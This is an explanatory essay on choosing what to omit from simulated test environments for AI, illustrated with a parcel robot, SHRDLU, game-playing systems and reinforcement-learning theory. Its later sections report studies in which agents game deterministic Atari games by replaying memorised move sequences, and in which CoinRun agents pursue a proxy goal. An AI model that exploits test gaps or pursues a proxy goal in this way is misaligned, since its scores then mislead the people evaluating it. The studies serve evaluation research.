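# Choosing which parts of the world to simulate when testing an AI system for general intelligence

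## Why every simulated test leaves something out

A simulated test environment is a computer program that stands in for a real situation, so that people can train or test an artificial intelligence (AI) system without the expense, delay or danger of the real situation. Engineers test robots in simulated buildings, software companies try out customer-service systems on simulated customers, and researchers have long used board games and video games to compare methods. All of these programs leave out most of the world, often without harm. But a system's score depends only on how it handles what the builders included, and the system may do well using methods that would fail anywhere else. An observer can then mistake a narrow skill for general intelligence.

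An *environment* is what a system acts in. It includes the possible states, what the system observes, the actions it can take, how states change, and what counts as reward or success. A *policy* is the rule, written down or not, that the system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In most current systems, the rule is encoded in the numerical settings of a neural network, which training adjusts so that rewards come more often.

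Suppose a company wants a robot to carry parcels from the post room of a large building to the offices. Training it in the real corridors would take months and disrupt the staff, so the company's engineers build a simulation of the building. The simulation has the real floor plan and solid walls, but its doors are always open, because a gap in a wall is much easier to program than a hinged panel with a handle. The robot earns a reward for each delivery, and after enough trials it delivers reliably in the simulation. But people shut doors in the real building, and the robot has had no practice opening them.

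The engineers have made a *partial simulation*, a simulated environment that models some features of the real situation and leaves out, holds constant or simplifies the rest. Each feature treated in one of these three ways is an *omission*. The simulated corridors may have no people in them, which is an omission in the everyday sense. Doors that never close are also an omission, and so is a wheel sensor that reports exact distances even though real wheels slip.

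A programmer could improve a simulated building by adding hinges to its doors. The hinges would then need some stiffness, which varies with damp and wear in a real building. Some doors would need locks, and some locks would need a person with a card, who may not be at her desk. A program holds a finite number of variables and rules, and somebody has to choose them because the building doesn't come with a list. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) made a closely related point about a program by Patrick Winston that learned what an arch is from examples and counter-examples. Winston had supplied the relations the program could use in its description, such as "left-of" and "supported by". Dreyfus argued that without such a selection, any objects share an indefinitely large number of relationships. Picking out the few that matter is the first stage of learning,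 and Winston had done this for the program.

Even the features that a simulation includes are only approximate. A simulated floor may have the same grip everywhere, while the real one has carpet, tiles and a wet patch by the entrance. The roboticist Nick Jakobi based a method of training robots on the premise that a simulation models finitely many things and models them inexactly. Every simulator therefore leaves something out, and whether the omissions matter depends largely on what it is used for.

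### Three uses of a simulation

The simplest use of a simulator is to train a system for a single task. A company that wants a robot to deliver parcels in one building can judge its simulator by how the robot performs there. If the robot copes, the simulator was good enough, however crude. If the robot stops at a shut door, the engineers know what to add. The company doesn't mind ending up with a *specialist*, a system whose success depends on features peculiar to one environment or a narrow family of environments. The robot can rely on this building's layout because it only has to work there.

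A simulation can also test a single task, for instance to predict how often a robot would deliver before anyone buys it. This places greater demands on the simulator, because the engineers will act on the prediction before they can check it in the real building. If the simulation leaves the doors open, it will overstate how often every robot would deliver, by an amount that depends on how many doors people keep shut. Still, the engineers know which building they need to simulate, so they can walk its corridors, count the doors, and later compare the simulated score with the real one.

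Testing for general ability gives them no building to walk through. *General ability* is the capacity to do well, or to learn quickly to do well, across environments and tasks the system was not prepared for, and nobody can list those environments in order to check the simulation against each. Omissions also weigh more heavily here. Part of what people mean by general ability is coping with things that no one foresaw, whereas a simulator contains, more or less, what its builders did foresee. In deciding which features of a building to model, the engineers have already sorted a good deal of the relevant from the irrelevant, and the system under test gets the benefit of their judgement. Nor does the score by itself tell them which sort of system they have. A robot that could learn its way around any building and a robot that has merely fitted itself to gaps in walls may both deliver every parcel.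 (Whether practice in narrow environments could nonetheless produce general ability, a question that the AI researcher Richard Ngo has taken up, is a separate matter.)

### The blocks world and its critics

AI researchers met this problem early. Around 1970, several programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked in what became known as the blocks world, a handful of simple toy solids that a program could describe, recognise or stack. The best known was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, explained that he "pretended" to be talking to a simple robot with a hand and an eye. The user typed English sentences at a terminal, and the program typed answers and carried out commands in a simulated scene on a display screen.

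SHRDLU could do a surprising amount. In the sample conversation that Dreyfus reprints, the user asks for a big red block, and the program first moves the green block on top of it to a free space. When the user asks it to grasp "the pyramid" and there are three in the scene, it replies that it does not understand which one he means. Later, when one pyramid has just come up in the conversation, it can tell which one "the pyramid" refers to. The program could also answer questions about when and why it had made an earlier move, and it could take in new facts. The user types that he owns the blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid, and SHRDLU stores two theorems about owning. When he then asks whether he owns the box, which has a pyramid in it, the program prints "no".

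SHRDLU's simulated world was very bare. The hand never slipped, there were no shadows or clutter to obscure the eye's view, and nothing on the table moved unless the program moved it. Winograd left out speech because voice communication raised hard technical problems of its own. Other omissions were harder to see from the conversation. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in an analysis quoted by Dreyfus that SHRDLU tested for ownership only by checking for a tag reading "owned". The program could not recall how anyone had acquired a box or look for a receipt, and it treated a request to move an owned box like any other request. The tag was enough in the blocks world because nobody there bought, lent or stole anything.

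Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged to an audience in Tokyo that programs of SHRDLU's generation had handled more of the problems of language than earlier programs by restricting what they talked about to a very narrow domain. He also warned against judging a language program by how good its responses look, since a special-purpose trick may have produced them. His example was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist. When someone typed "I am" followed by any words, ELIZA replied "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Any sentence containing "mother" could prompt a request to hear more about the family. The setting made these replies convincing, because people expect a psychiatrist to make remarks with no obvious connection to what they have just said. The same replies from a booking clerk would have convinced nobody. Winograd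 told an interviewer in 1991 that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue line by line, and that no one had tried to make the program usable by strangers.

His colleagues Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert called such settings "micro-worlds". In a 1970 memo, which Dreyfus quotes, they described a micro-world as a "fairyland" so simplified that almost every true statement about it would be false of the real world. They still proposed to build a collection of them, hoping that researchers could extend and combine them until they approached the real world. This hope depended on there being a limit to how much there is to know. Minsky and Papert took a snippet of conversation in which a girl named Janet offers her lollipop for another child's ball, and began to list what a listener must understand to follow it, including time, space, ownership, bargaining, pretending, and how to compare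 the value of food with that of toys. The list looked endless, but they conjectured that it was "only large" and that new entries would in time become harder to find and easier to do without.

Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, doubted that systems built for a table-top world could be extended to larger ones. James Lighthill was an applied mathematician from outside the field, whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an independent view of AI. He argued that programs for solving problems in "abstract play situations" worked when, and only when, their programmers had put in a substantial quantity of human knowledge about the particular domain, and that general-purpose programs had always disappointed on actual problems. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge as the store gets bigger.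 Ten items have 1,024 possible subsets, and fifty have about a million billion. He praised SHRDLU in a postscript, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. Some of its methods, such as settling ambiguities by proving theorems, depended on there being so little to talk about. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply the Council published alongside the report, objected that such work had its own scientific aim, to find out which mechanisms can give rise to intelligent behaviour. That is a fair reason to study blocks, but it does not make success with them evidence of success elsewhere.

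Dreyfus's objection went further, because no increase in computing power would have met it. He granted that physicists can study a simple isolated system and then add complications, since the same basic laws presumably govern the parts and the whole, but he argued that everyday life can't be divided into isolated parts in this way. The world of business or of the theatre is a local elaboration of a common human world and makes sense only to someone who already lives in that common world. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, concluded that micro-worlds are "isolated meaningless domains" which nobody could combine or extend into the everyday world.

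One of Dreyfus's examples does not depend on this philosophy. Adolfo Guzman had written a program that identified the separate solids in a line drawing of overlapping boxes by classifying their corners into eight types. It failed on shadows. David Waltz added three more primitives, and the improved program could tell whether a line was a shadow, a crack or the edge of an object. The program did generalise, but only within its domain. Dreyfus observed that every technique relied on straight lines meeting at corners, so none was of any use on a scene with curved objects. Someone who tested only with drawings of boxes would have seen steady progress in machine vision and missed this limitation.

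Some of this criticism is out of date. Lighthill and Dreyfus were attacking programs whose knowledge people had entered by hand. Current language models learn from enormous quantities of text and can easily explain what Janet wants with the ball. Minsky and Papert's guess that the list was large but not endless looks more plausible now than it did in the 1970s, though nobody ever finished writing it out. But a program's success in a world from which its author has removed most of the difficulties is still weak evidence that it will succeed where they remain, whether the program learns or was programmed by hand.

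### Games won by specialists

Games seemed a better test than blocks because nobody had to simplify them first. Several researchers had told Lighthill that chess and draughts were ideal because they gave great scope for ingenuity and wasted little programming effort on inessentials. He recommended computer chess to anyone wondering how close machine intelligence was. Chess has so many possible positions that a computer's speed might not be decisive, so a game against a person would test whether speed could outweigh human pattern recognition, flexibility and capacity to learn. In 1972 the best programs played about as well as members of an English county club. They looked a few moves ahead and rated the resulting positions with a formula that gave a weight to each of many features. People had put the formula together from their own knowledge of chess, and Lighthill wrote that "the intelligence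 contribution is human".

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using much the same method on much faster, purpose-built hardware. Researchers then turned to the board game Go, where good players talk of intuition and that kind of search does not work. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Next came StarCraft II, a war video game in which players act in real time and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, in 2019.

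Specialized systems mastered each of these games, which many people had expected to require something like general intelligence because humans use theirs to play. Deep Blue could not have played draughts without new programming, and AlphaStar needed a separately trained network for each of StarCraft's three factions. Deep Blue's makers had built in its skill, while the later systems learned much of theirs. The methods had therefore become more general, but the policies they produced had not. Fixed rules, an undisputed winner and as many practice games as the computers could run had made it possible to succeed without a human player's broad abilities.

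These programs were so obviously narrow that they fooled nobody for long. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. Current language models are far broader: the same model can draft a contract, correct a program and discuss chess openings. This breadth makes it harder to recognise when a model has succeeded as a specialist. A model that steers the delivery robot through the simulated building and delivers every parcel may have practised at length in that simulator, or in near copies of it, and may depend on the open doors as completely as a robot that can do nothing else. But an observer who has seen the model do many other things will naturally credit the result to its general ability.

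## Deciding what can be left out

An observer is less likely to give the parcel robot too much credit if its builders write down, before any test, what a good score is supposed to show. The builders need the same note for themselves, because they can't decide what to model until they know what the test is for. They can work in four steps:

1. Write down the claim that the test must support.
2. List the tasks that the claim covers.
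3. List the features of the real situation.
4. For each feature, ask whether any task on the list depends on it. If none does, leave the feature out.

The claim might be that the robot can deliver parcels to any office in this building during working hours. The tasks are deliveries to each office, perhaps sixty of them, at various times of day. To list the features, an engineer can follow the porter who does the round now and note whatever makes him slow down or change course. She notes doors, people, a lift and a wet patch by the entrance, then adds the colour of the walls and the pictures on them. Anything she misses is left out of the simulation without anyone deciding to omit it, and the fourth step can't restore it. The features that remain after the fourth step are roughly what Jakobi calls the *base set*, the real interactions that a simulation models and that a controller may safely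 rely on.

Applying the fourth step requires knowing what "depends" means. A delivery seems to depend on whether a door is shut but not on the colour of the walls, though many features are less clear. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, have a definition that settles some of the unclear cases.

### When a task depends on a feature

These researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the system picks an action, and the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and that action. *State abstraction* means treating several states as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the known ways of doing this into five types, according to what each preserves. The strictest type preserves the environment's whole one-step behaviour.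 *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) had already used a condition of this kind to shrink planning problems. States belong in the same group if, for each action, they have the same probability of leading to each group.

To apply the strict condition to a single feature, split every state into y, the value of that feature, and x, the values of everything else. The feature can go if, for every x and every action a, a change from one value y₁ to another value y₂ alters neither the expected reward R nor the probability P of reaching each next x:

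R(x, y₁, a) = R(x, y₂, a)

P(next x | x, y₁, a) = P(next x | x, y₂, a)

The next value of y doesn't matter. When both equations hold, the feature never affects x, so it can't affect later rewards either, and the engineers can fix it at any value.

If two states of the building differ only in whether the corridor is white or green, rolling forward moves the robot equally far in both, and leaving a parcel at the right office earns the same reward, so the simulation can leave out wall colour. If the states differ only in whether the door ahead is open, rolling forward carries the robot through in one and leaves it against the door in the other, so the simulation has to include whether the door is open. It also has to include time of day, because people shut their doors when they go home. The hour doesn't change what the wheels do or what a delivery earns, but it changes the chances of meeting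 a shut door a few steps later. The engineers can leave it out only if they limit their claim to hours when doors are equally likely to be shut.

If someone adds the task "go to the red room", the simulation must include wall colour again, even though the building hasn't changed. Colour still doesn't affect how the robot's wheels turn, but the robot now earns a reward for stopping in a red room and none for stopping in a blue one.

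Even a feature that passes this test may affect a particular robot. Suppose a robot learned in earlier training to stop at green walls. It will deliver every parcel in a simulation with white walls but none in the real corridor, where the walls are green, even though the task doesn't depend on wall colour. The test ensures an unchanged score only for policies that ignore the feature. It also assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, but a robot with a camera has to work this out from what it sees, for example by telling a white door from a white wall.

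### Asking for less

The strict condition keeps many features that a good policy would never use. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) proposed a weaker one, under which a feature is irrelevant if the same action is best whatever the feature's value. They tried it on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger at one of four marked squares on a small grid and drives to another. Until the passenger gets in, the destination makes no difference to where the taxi should go. Jong and Stone trained a system on the task 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and applied a statistical test to the values it had learned for each action. With the passenger waiting in the top left corner, they found the destination irrelevant on every square. With the passenger on board, the destination mattered on all but four squares, where driving north was best for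 every destination.

Leaving out a feature that doesn't affect the best action can still make a system learn the wrong choice elsewhere, as a four-state example shows. At the start, one action gives no reward but leads to a state where the system can earn 3, for a total of 3. The other gives a reward of 1 immediately but leads to a state where the system can earn only 1 more, for a total of 2. The two later states differ only in a feature that doesn't affect the best action in them. If the simulation leaves that feature out, the two states merge, so both opening actions seem to lead to the same place and the system learns to take the immediate 1. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report the general result that merging states that share only a best action can produce a worse policy, while merging states that share both the best action and its value is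 safe for planning.

A tester has another reason for caution, because the system under test may be far from optimal. Suppose the building has an open stairwell that no sensible route goes near. The weaker condition lets the engineers leave it out, because the best action at every point is the same with or without it. But then a clumsy robot that would have fallen down the stairs scores as well as a careful one.

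A builder can use *value equivalence* to specify which policies the simulation has to get right. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines the term for models that a system learns and then plans with, but the definition applies equally well to a hand-built simulator. It starts with a set of policies and a set of functions that each assign a value to every state. A *Bellman update* takes one policy and one of these functions and computes a new value for each state by adding the expected reward for the policy's next action to the expected discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy and every function in the two sets.

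A model can meet this definition even if its transition probabilities are wrong. Suppose the real robot drifts into the left or right half of the corridor with equal chance, while the simulated one always keeps left. If every function in the set gives the two halves the same value, the updates agree and the error does no harm. But a tester who expects clumsy robots can add clumsy policies to the set, along with functions that give the foot of the stairs a low value. The model then has to include the stairwell.

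### How each new task shrinks the list of omissions

One task is enough to keep a feature in the simulation. The table marks which of four features matter to each of three tasks.

| Feature | Deliver to a numbered office | Go to the red room | Get the occupant's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open or shut | matters | matters | matters |
| Wall colour | no effect | matters | no effect |
| Language the occupant speaks | no effect | no effect | matters |
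| Subjects of the pictures | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Adding a task can never let the engineers drop a feature they previously had to keep. If the robot only delivers parcels, they can drop three of the four features. If it must also find the red room, they can drop two, and if it must collect signatures as well, they can drop only the pictures. If it must then also meet a visitor by the picture of the harbour, they have to keep the pictures too.

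Walsh and colleagues built this rule into an algorithm for carrying an abstraction from old tasks to new ones. It solves a sample of tasks and keeps every feature that was relevant to at least one of them. Their guarantees hold only for a large sample. They warn that if the sample is small or the new task is rare, the algorithm may have discarded a feature that the new task needs. A builder who writes the list of tasks by hand runs the same risk, since forty tasks are only a sample of what a broad claim covers.

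The builder also has to test removing features together as well as one at a time. Jong and Stone describe a relevant feature that appears twice in the state. The simulated building might record that a door is shut in both the angle of the hinge and a lamp above the frame. Either record can be removed if the other stays, but a builder who tests them separately and then deletes both loses the information about whether the door is shut.

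A claim of general ability isn't limited to a finite list of tasks, and nearly any feature of the building could matter to some task, such as finding the office with the most worn carpet. The definition of value equivalence leads to the same conclusion when every policy and every function is allowed. A function that is 0 in all states reduces the update to the reward, so the simulation must have all the rewards right. A function that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere adds the discounted probability of reaching that state, so the simulation must have all the probabilities right too. It can leave out only features that no task could ever involve, such as the exact route of a cable inside a wall that nobody will open. Even a complete simulation of the building covers only one environment, while *universal intelligence*, a formal measure of general ability, covers every environment that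 a computer could run.

The practical solution is to claim less. Engineers could afford to build a simulator that supports the claim that a robot can find its way to a named room in an office building with ordinary doors, but they would have to model almost everything to support the claim that it is generally intelligent.

### Small errors over many steps

The conditions so far require an exact match, but no simulated hinge is exactly as stiff as the real one. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far a policy's score in an approximate model can differ from its score in the real environment. The score is the sum of all future rewards, with each successive step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, the discount, which is slightly below 1. Distant rewards therefore count for less, and the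 score effectively covers about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

difference in score ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities from any state. The L1 error for a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every next state.

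Suppose the rewards are exact, the discount is 0.99 and the L1 error is 0.01 per step, so the simulation gives half of one per cent of the probability to the wrong next states. The highest possible score is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The bound on the difference between the scores in the simulation and in the building is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²), or 49.5. A robot that scores 80 in the simulation is therefore guaranteed only 30.5 in the building.

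Lobel and Parr showed that the standard bound is too pessimistic, because its proof assumes that the model can misplace a further share of the probability at every step, even after the total misplaced exceeds all the probability there is. They instead tracked the overlap between the simulated and real distributions of states. In this case, at least 99.5 per cent of the overlap is preserved at each step, so about 61 per cent is left after a hundred steps. This lowers the limit on the difference in scores from 49.5 to about 33.1. No smaller limit is possible, since some pairs of environments differ by exactly that much. For example, suppose a simulated robot earns 1 at every step forever, and the real robot does the same but has a 1 in 200 chance at each step of getting stuck for good. The simulated score is 100 and the real one is about 66.9.

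The possible loss doubles when the simulation is used for training. The system then looks for the policy with the highest simulated score, so it may choose one that the simulation scores too high over a better one that it scores too low. The possible loss is much smaller for short tasks. With a discount of 0.9, which covers about ten steps, the same transition error can cause a loss of at most about 4 per cent of the highest possible score, compared with 33 per cent over a hundred steps.

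All these figures are worst cases, and a real gap may be much smaller. The lemma also provides no reassurance about leaving out whole features, because ε_T is the largest error in any state. If a simulation has no doors, its error is tiny in almost every state. But where the real world has a shut door, the simulated robot is certain to roll through while the real one stays where it is, which gives the maximum L1 error of 2. Even Lobel and Parr's formula then allows a gap of 99 points out of 100. A builder can use the lemma to judge how precisely to model a door's hinges, but not to justify leaving them out.

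### What a system has to know about its environment

All this would matter less if a capable system could manage without knowing much about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, any system that can meet a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one. This result points against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and reacting without any internal representation.

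The assumptions are strong. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, the system can get from any state to any other, and it sees the whole state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the lift and then room 12, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The system needn't be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that on every goal up to depth n it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. An outsider who can see only which actions the system chooses for which goals can then work out the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

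√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the system either-or goals. Suppose the robot must use its first move to choose between two goals: that a sticky door opens on at least k of the robot's next pushes, or that it opens on fewer. A competent robot will choose the more likely one, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows how often the door opens. For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives an error of at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101. The ability to carry out longer plans therefore implies a more accurate model.

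For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the formula permits an error at depth 101 of nearly five times the probability itself, so a system could meet all those goals and know almost nothing about the event. Richens and colleagues also proved that a system pursuing only immediate results need not have learned any of the probabilities. They then tested a version of their method on systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These systems failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to systems that see only part of the state.

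The theorem covers only the environment in which the system meets its goals. A robot that meets hundreds of goals in the simulated building must have learned how that building works, including that its doorways are always clear, but its success is no evidence that it knows anything about doors. Richens and colleagues add that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than meeting new goals in the same one, because the system must also know what causes what. Their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, so a tester may be able to examine a system's grasp of one environment with a modest number of well-chosen tasks, but those tasks can't test anything the environment leaves out.

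### Whether competence in the parts adds up

No simulator can hold everything, so a builder might make many simulators, each covering part of the world, and add up the results. Minsky and Papert hoped to learn how to "knit" their micro-worlds together in this way. Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, pointed out that newer research in simulated worlds also assumes that competence in handling the world as a whole separates into competence in handling various parts of it, which can then be joined up. He called this a *separability hypothesis*. The Dreyfus brothers had ruled this out on principle. Schlangen says researchers should state the assumption openly, but he doesn't test it.

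The parcel robot can be tested in two simulations, one with doors but no people and the other with people but no doors. In the first, it should always open a shut door. In the second, it learns to steer round people and to wait when they block the way. After getting full marks in both, the robot comes to a shut door in the real building and can see a meeting through the glass. A policy that opens the door and a policy that leaves the parcel outside could both have earned full marks in both simulations, so a tester can't tell from the scores which policy this robot has. The hypothesis is therefore false as a general rule.

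Two parts of the world can be tested separately without losing anything if neither changes how the other behaves or what the robot should do about it, and the robot never has to choose between them. The grip of the carpet on the third floor and the timing of the lift are one example. But much of what makes a real building difficult comes from combinations. A list of requirements for general-intelligence environments by Sam Adams and others, which Schlangen reproduces, begins with objects that are diverse and interact.

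Adding up the parts also fails if they don't test what their names suggest. Schlangen distinguishes an ability in full from the ability "as required by" one task. His example of a test that fell short is visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures. Soon after the first large set of questions appeared in 2015, researchers found that programs that never saw the pictures could score competitively, because the wording of the questions often hinted at the answers. A good score therefore didn't establish the "vision" part of general competence.

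A builder can check the hypothesis for any two parts by putting them into one simulation and giving the system no extra practice. Suppose the robot completes 90 per cent of its trips with doors alone and 90 per cent with people alone. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it should complete about 81 per cent with both. A result near that figure is a reason to treat doors and people as separable for this robot. If it completes only 50 per cent, the combination adds a difficulty of its own. Twenty features form 190 pairs, which is a feasible number to test, but more than a million combinations of all sizes, so the builder has to choose which to try. The best candidates are features where one changes the right response to another, as the people in the meeting change what the robot should do about the door.

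## What a system learns when part of the world is missing

If the robot also trains in the simulation, leaving out doors does more than inflate its score. It changes what the robot learns.

Training adjusts the robot's network to favour actions that have earned a reward. In a building without shut doors, turning a handle never earns one, so the robot doesn't learn to do it. The robot also isn't penalised for relying on clear doorways. If it heads for every gap in the wall at full speed, it never hits anything and arrives sooner than if it slowed down to look.

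Suppose the engineers can choose between two robots. One is a specialist that rolls through doorways without checking them. It delivers 95 per cent of its parcels on time when the doors are open, but only 20 per cent when a door on the way is shut, and then only because somebody happens to open it. The other, more of a generalist, stops at each doorway and opens the door if necessary. Stopping makes it late more often than the specialist when the doors are open, but it delivers 85 per cent on time either way. In the simulation, where every door is open, the specialist scores ten points higher. The engineers would choose it, and training for the highest score would favour it too.

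In the real building, let p be the share of trips that meet a shut door. The specialist's success rate is then

0.95(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.95 − 0.75p

The specialist's on-time rate equals the generalist's 0.85 when p, the share of trips that meet a shut door, is 0.10/0.75, or 13.3 per cent (two trips in fifteen). Above that, the generalist is the better robot. At 30 per cent, the specialist delivers only 72.5 per cent of its parcels on time. The 0.10 is the specialist's lead with the doors open, which the engineers can read off the simulated scores. The 0.75 is how much a shut door lowers the specialist's rate, which they can't measure by testing in a building without shut doors.

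Adding a few shut doors to the simulation may not be enough. If 5 per cent of simulated trips include one, the specialist scores about 91 per cent and still ranks first.

A third robot might get through 95 per cent of open doors and 85 per cent of shut ones. It would beat both of the others in any building where people sometimes shut doors. In the simulation, though, it ties exactly with the specialist, so the reward doesn't favour either. Training is more likely to produce the specialist, because its behaviour is easier to learn without the use of handles.

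Other omissions do less harm. Suppose the simulated floor has the same grip everywhere, and real carpet lowers every robot's score by about five points. The simulated scores are too high, but a buyer choosing between robots would still pick the right one. Leaving out doors is worse because the test then measures how fast a robot can go through gaps. A builder can often distinguish these two kinds of omission by running several systems with and without the feature. If adding the feature lowers all the scores by similar amounts, the omission only made the test easier, but if it changes the systems' ranking, the test was measuring something else.

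### Games without chance

The Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, had no source of random numbers. The Arcade Learning Environment, a set of about 60 Atari games that researchers use to test for general competence, originally had none either. Each game always started in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always had the same result. A program could score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without using what was on the screen.

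Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used a program called the Brute to measure how well this works. The Brute keeps a branching record of the sequences of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. It follows the best sequence so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier trial under different rules, it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

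Machado and colleagues compared it on five games with two programs that learn to respond to the picture. One was DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network. The other, Sarsa, learns how much weight to give ready-made features of the screen. Each program played for 50 million frames, and its score was the average of its last 100 games. They then repeated the experiment with *sticky actions*. At every step there was a one in four chance that the game would repeat the program's previous move instead of using its new one.

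| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, original | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

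When randomness was added, the Brute lost between 62 and 100 per cent of its score and fell from first place to last in Asterix and Space Invaders. DQN never lost more than 11 per cent, and Sarsa never lost more than about 19 per cent, so the lack of randomness had made the games at most slightly easier for the two learning programs. But when the Brute was included in the comparison, some of the games had been tests of memory.

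Sticky actions defeat memorised play because delays add up. If a sequence calls for ten changes of move, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. A program that responds to the screen can correct for a late move, but one that replays a list soon makes moves meant for a situation that hasn't arisen. Randomising only the start of the game is much less effective. Some researchers had begun each test game with a random number of idle moves, but Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, because everything after the start is as predictable as before. In Freeway, the idle moves have no effect.

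Sticky actions affect only timing, but an Atari game has other features that never change, such as its colours and characters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses altered versions of the games that are meant to be simpler than the originals, and checks that they are with a user study. In one altered version of Amidar, non-expert players averaged about 360 points, compared with 115 in the original, although scores varied widely between players.

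### A coin that never moves

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well trained systems cope with new levels. The game can generate as many levels as a researcher wants, and memorising moves doesn't help if every level is different. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward.

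In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin in 100,000 video game levels. The obstacles varied, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. They distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which a system can't do anything sensible in the new environment.

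"Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same rewards in every training level, just as the two parcel robots score the same in a building with open doors. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in for the real goal when the stand-in is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features. The agents could also have learned "go to the end wall", which would fit the same behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going through it. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them.

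A tester who looked only at the trained agent's success rate could easily have missed this. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. A character running right often bumps into the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

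In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the trained agent could then find coins anywhere. But if doors were shut only 2 per cent of the time, training would still favour the specialist parcel robot. The two cases probably differ because an agent that pursues the coin loses nothing on ordinary levels, so a few unusual ones are enough to give it the higher score. The careful robot loses ten points whenever the doors are open, so shut doors have to be common enough to make up for that loss.

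There is no standard amount of variation to include, even when adding more takes no extra effort. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position in training within larger and larger regions around the corner. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

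Two further experiments show how hard it can be to notice that something is fixed. In one, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training hadn't distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from the learning method. In the other experiment, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the proportions were reversed, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, though they could use only half of them. The builder had varied the positions of the keys and chests from maze to maze, but not their ratio.

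### Traffic that does not react

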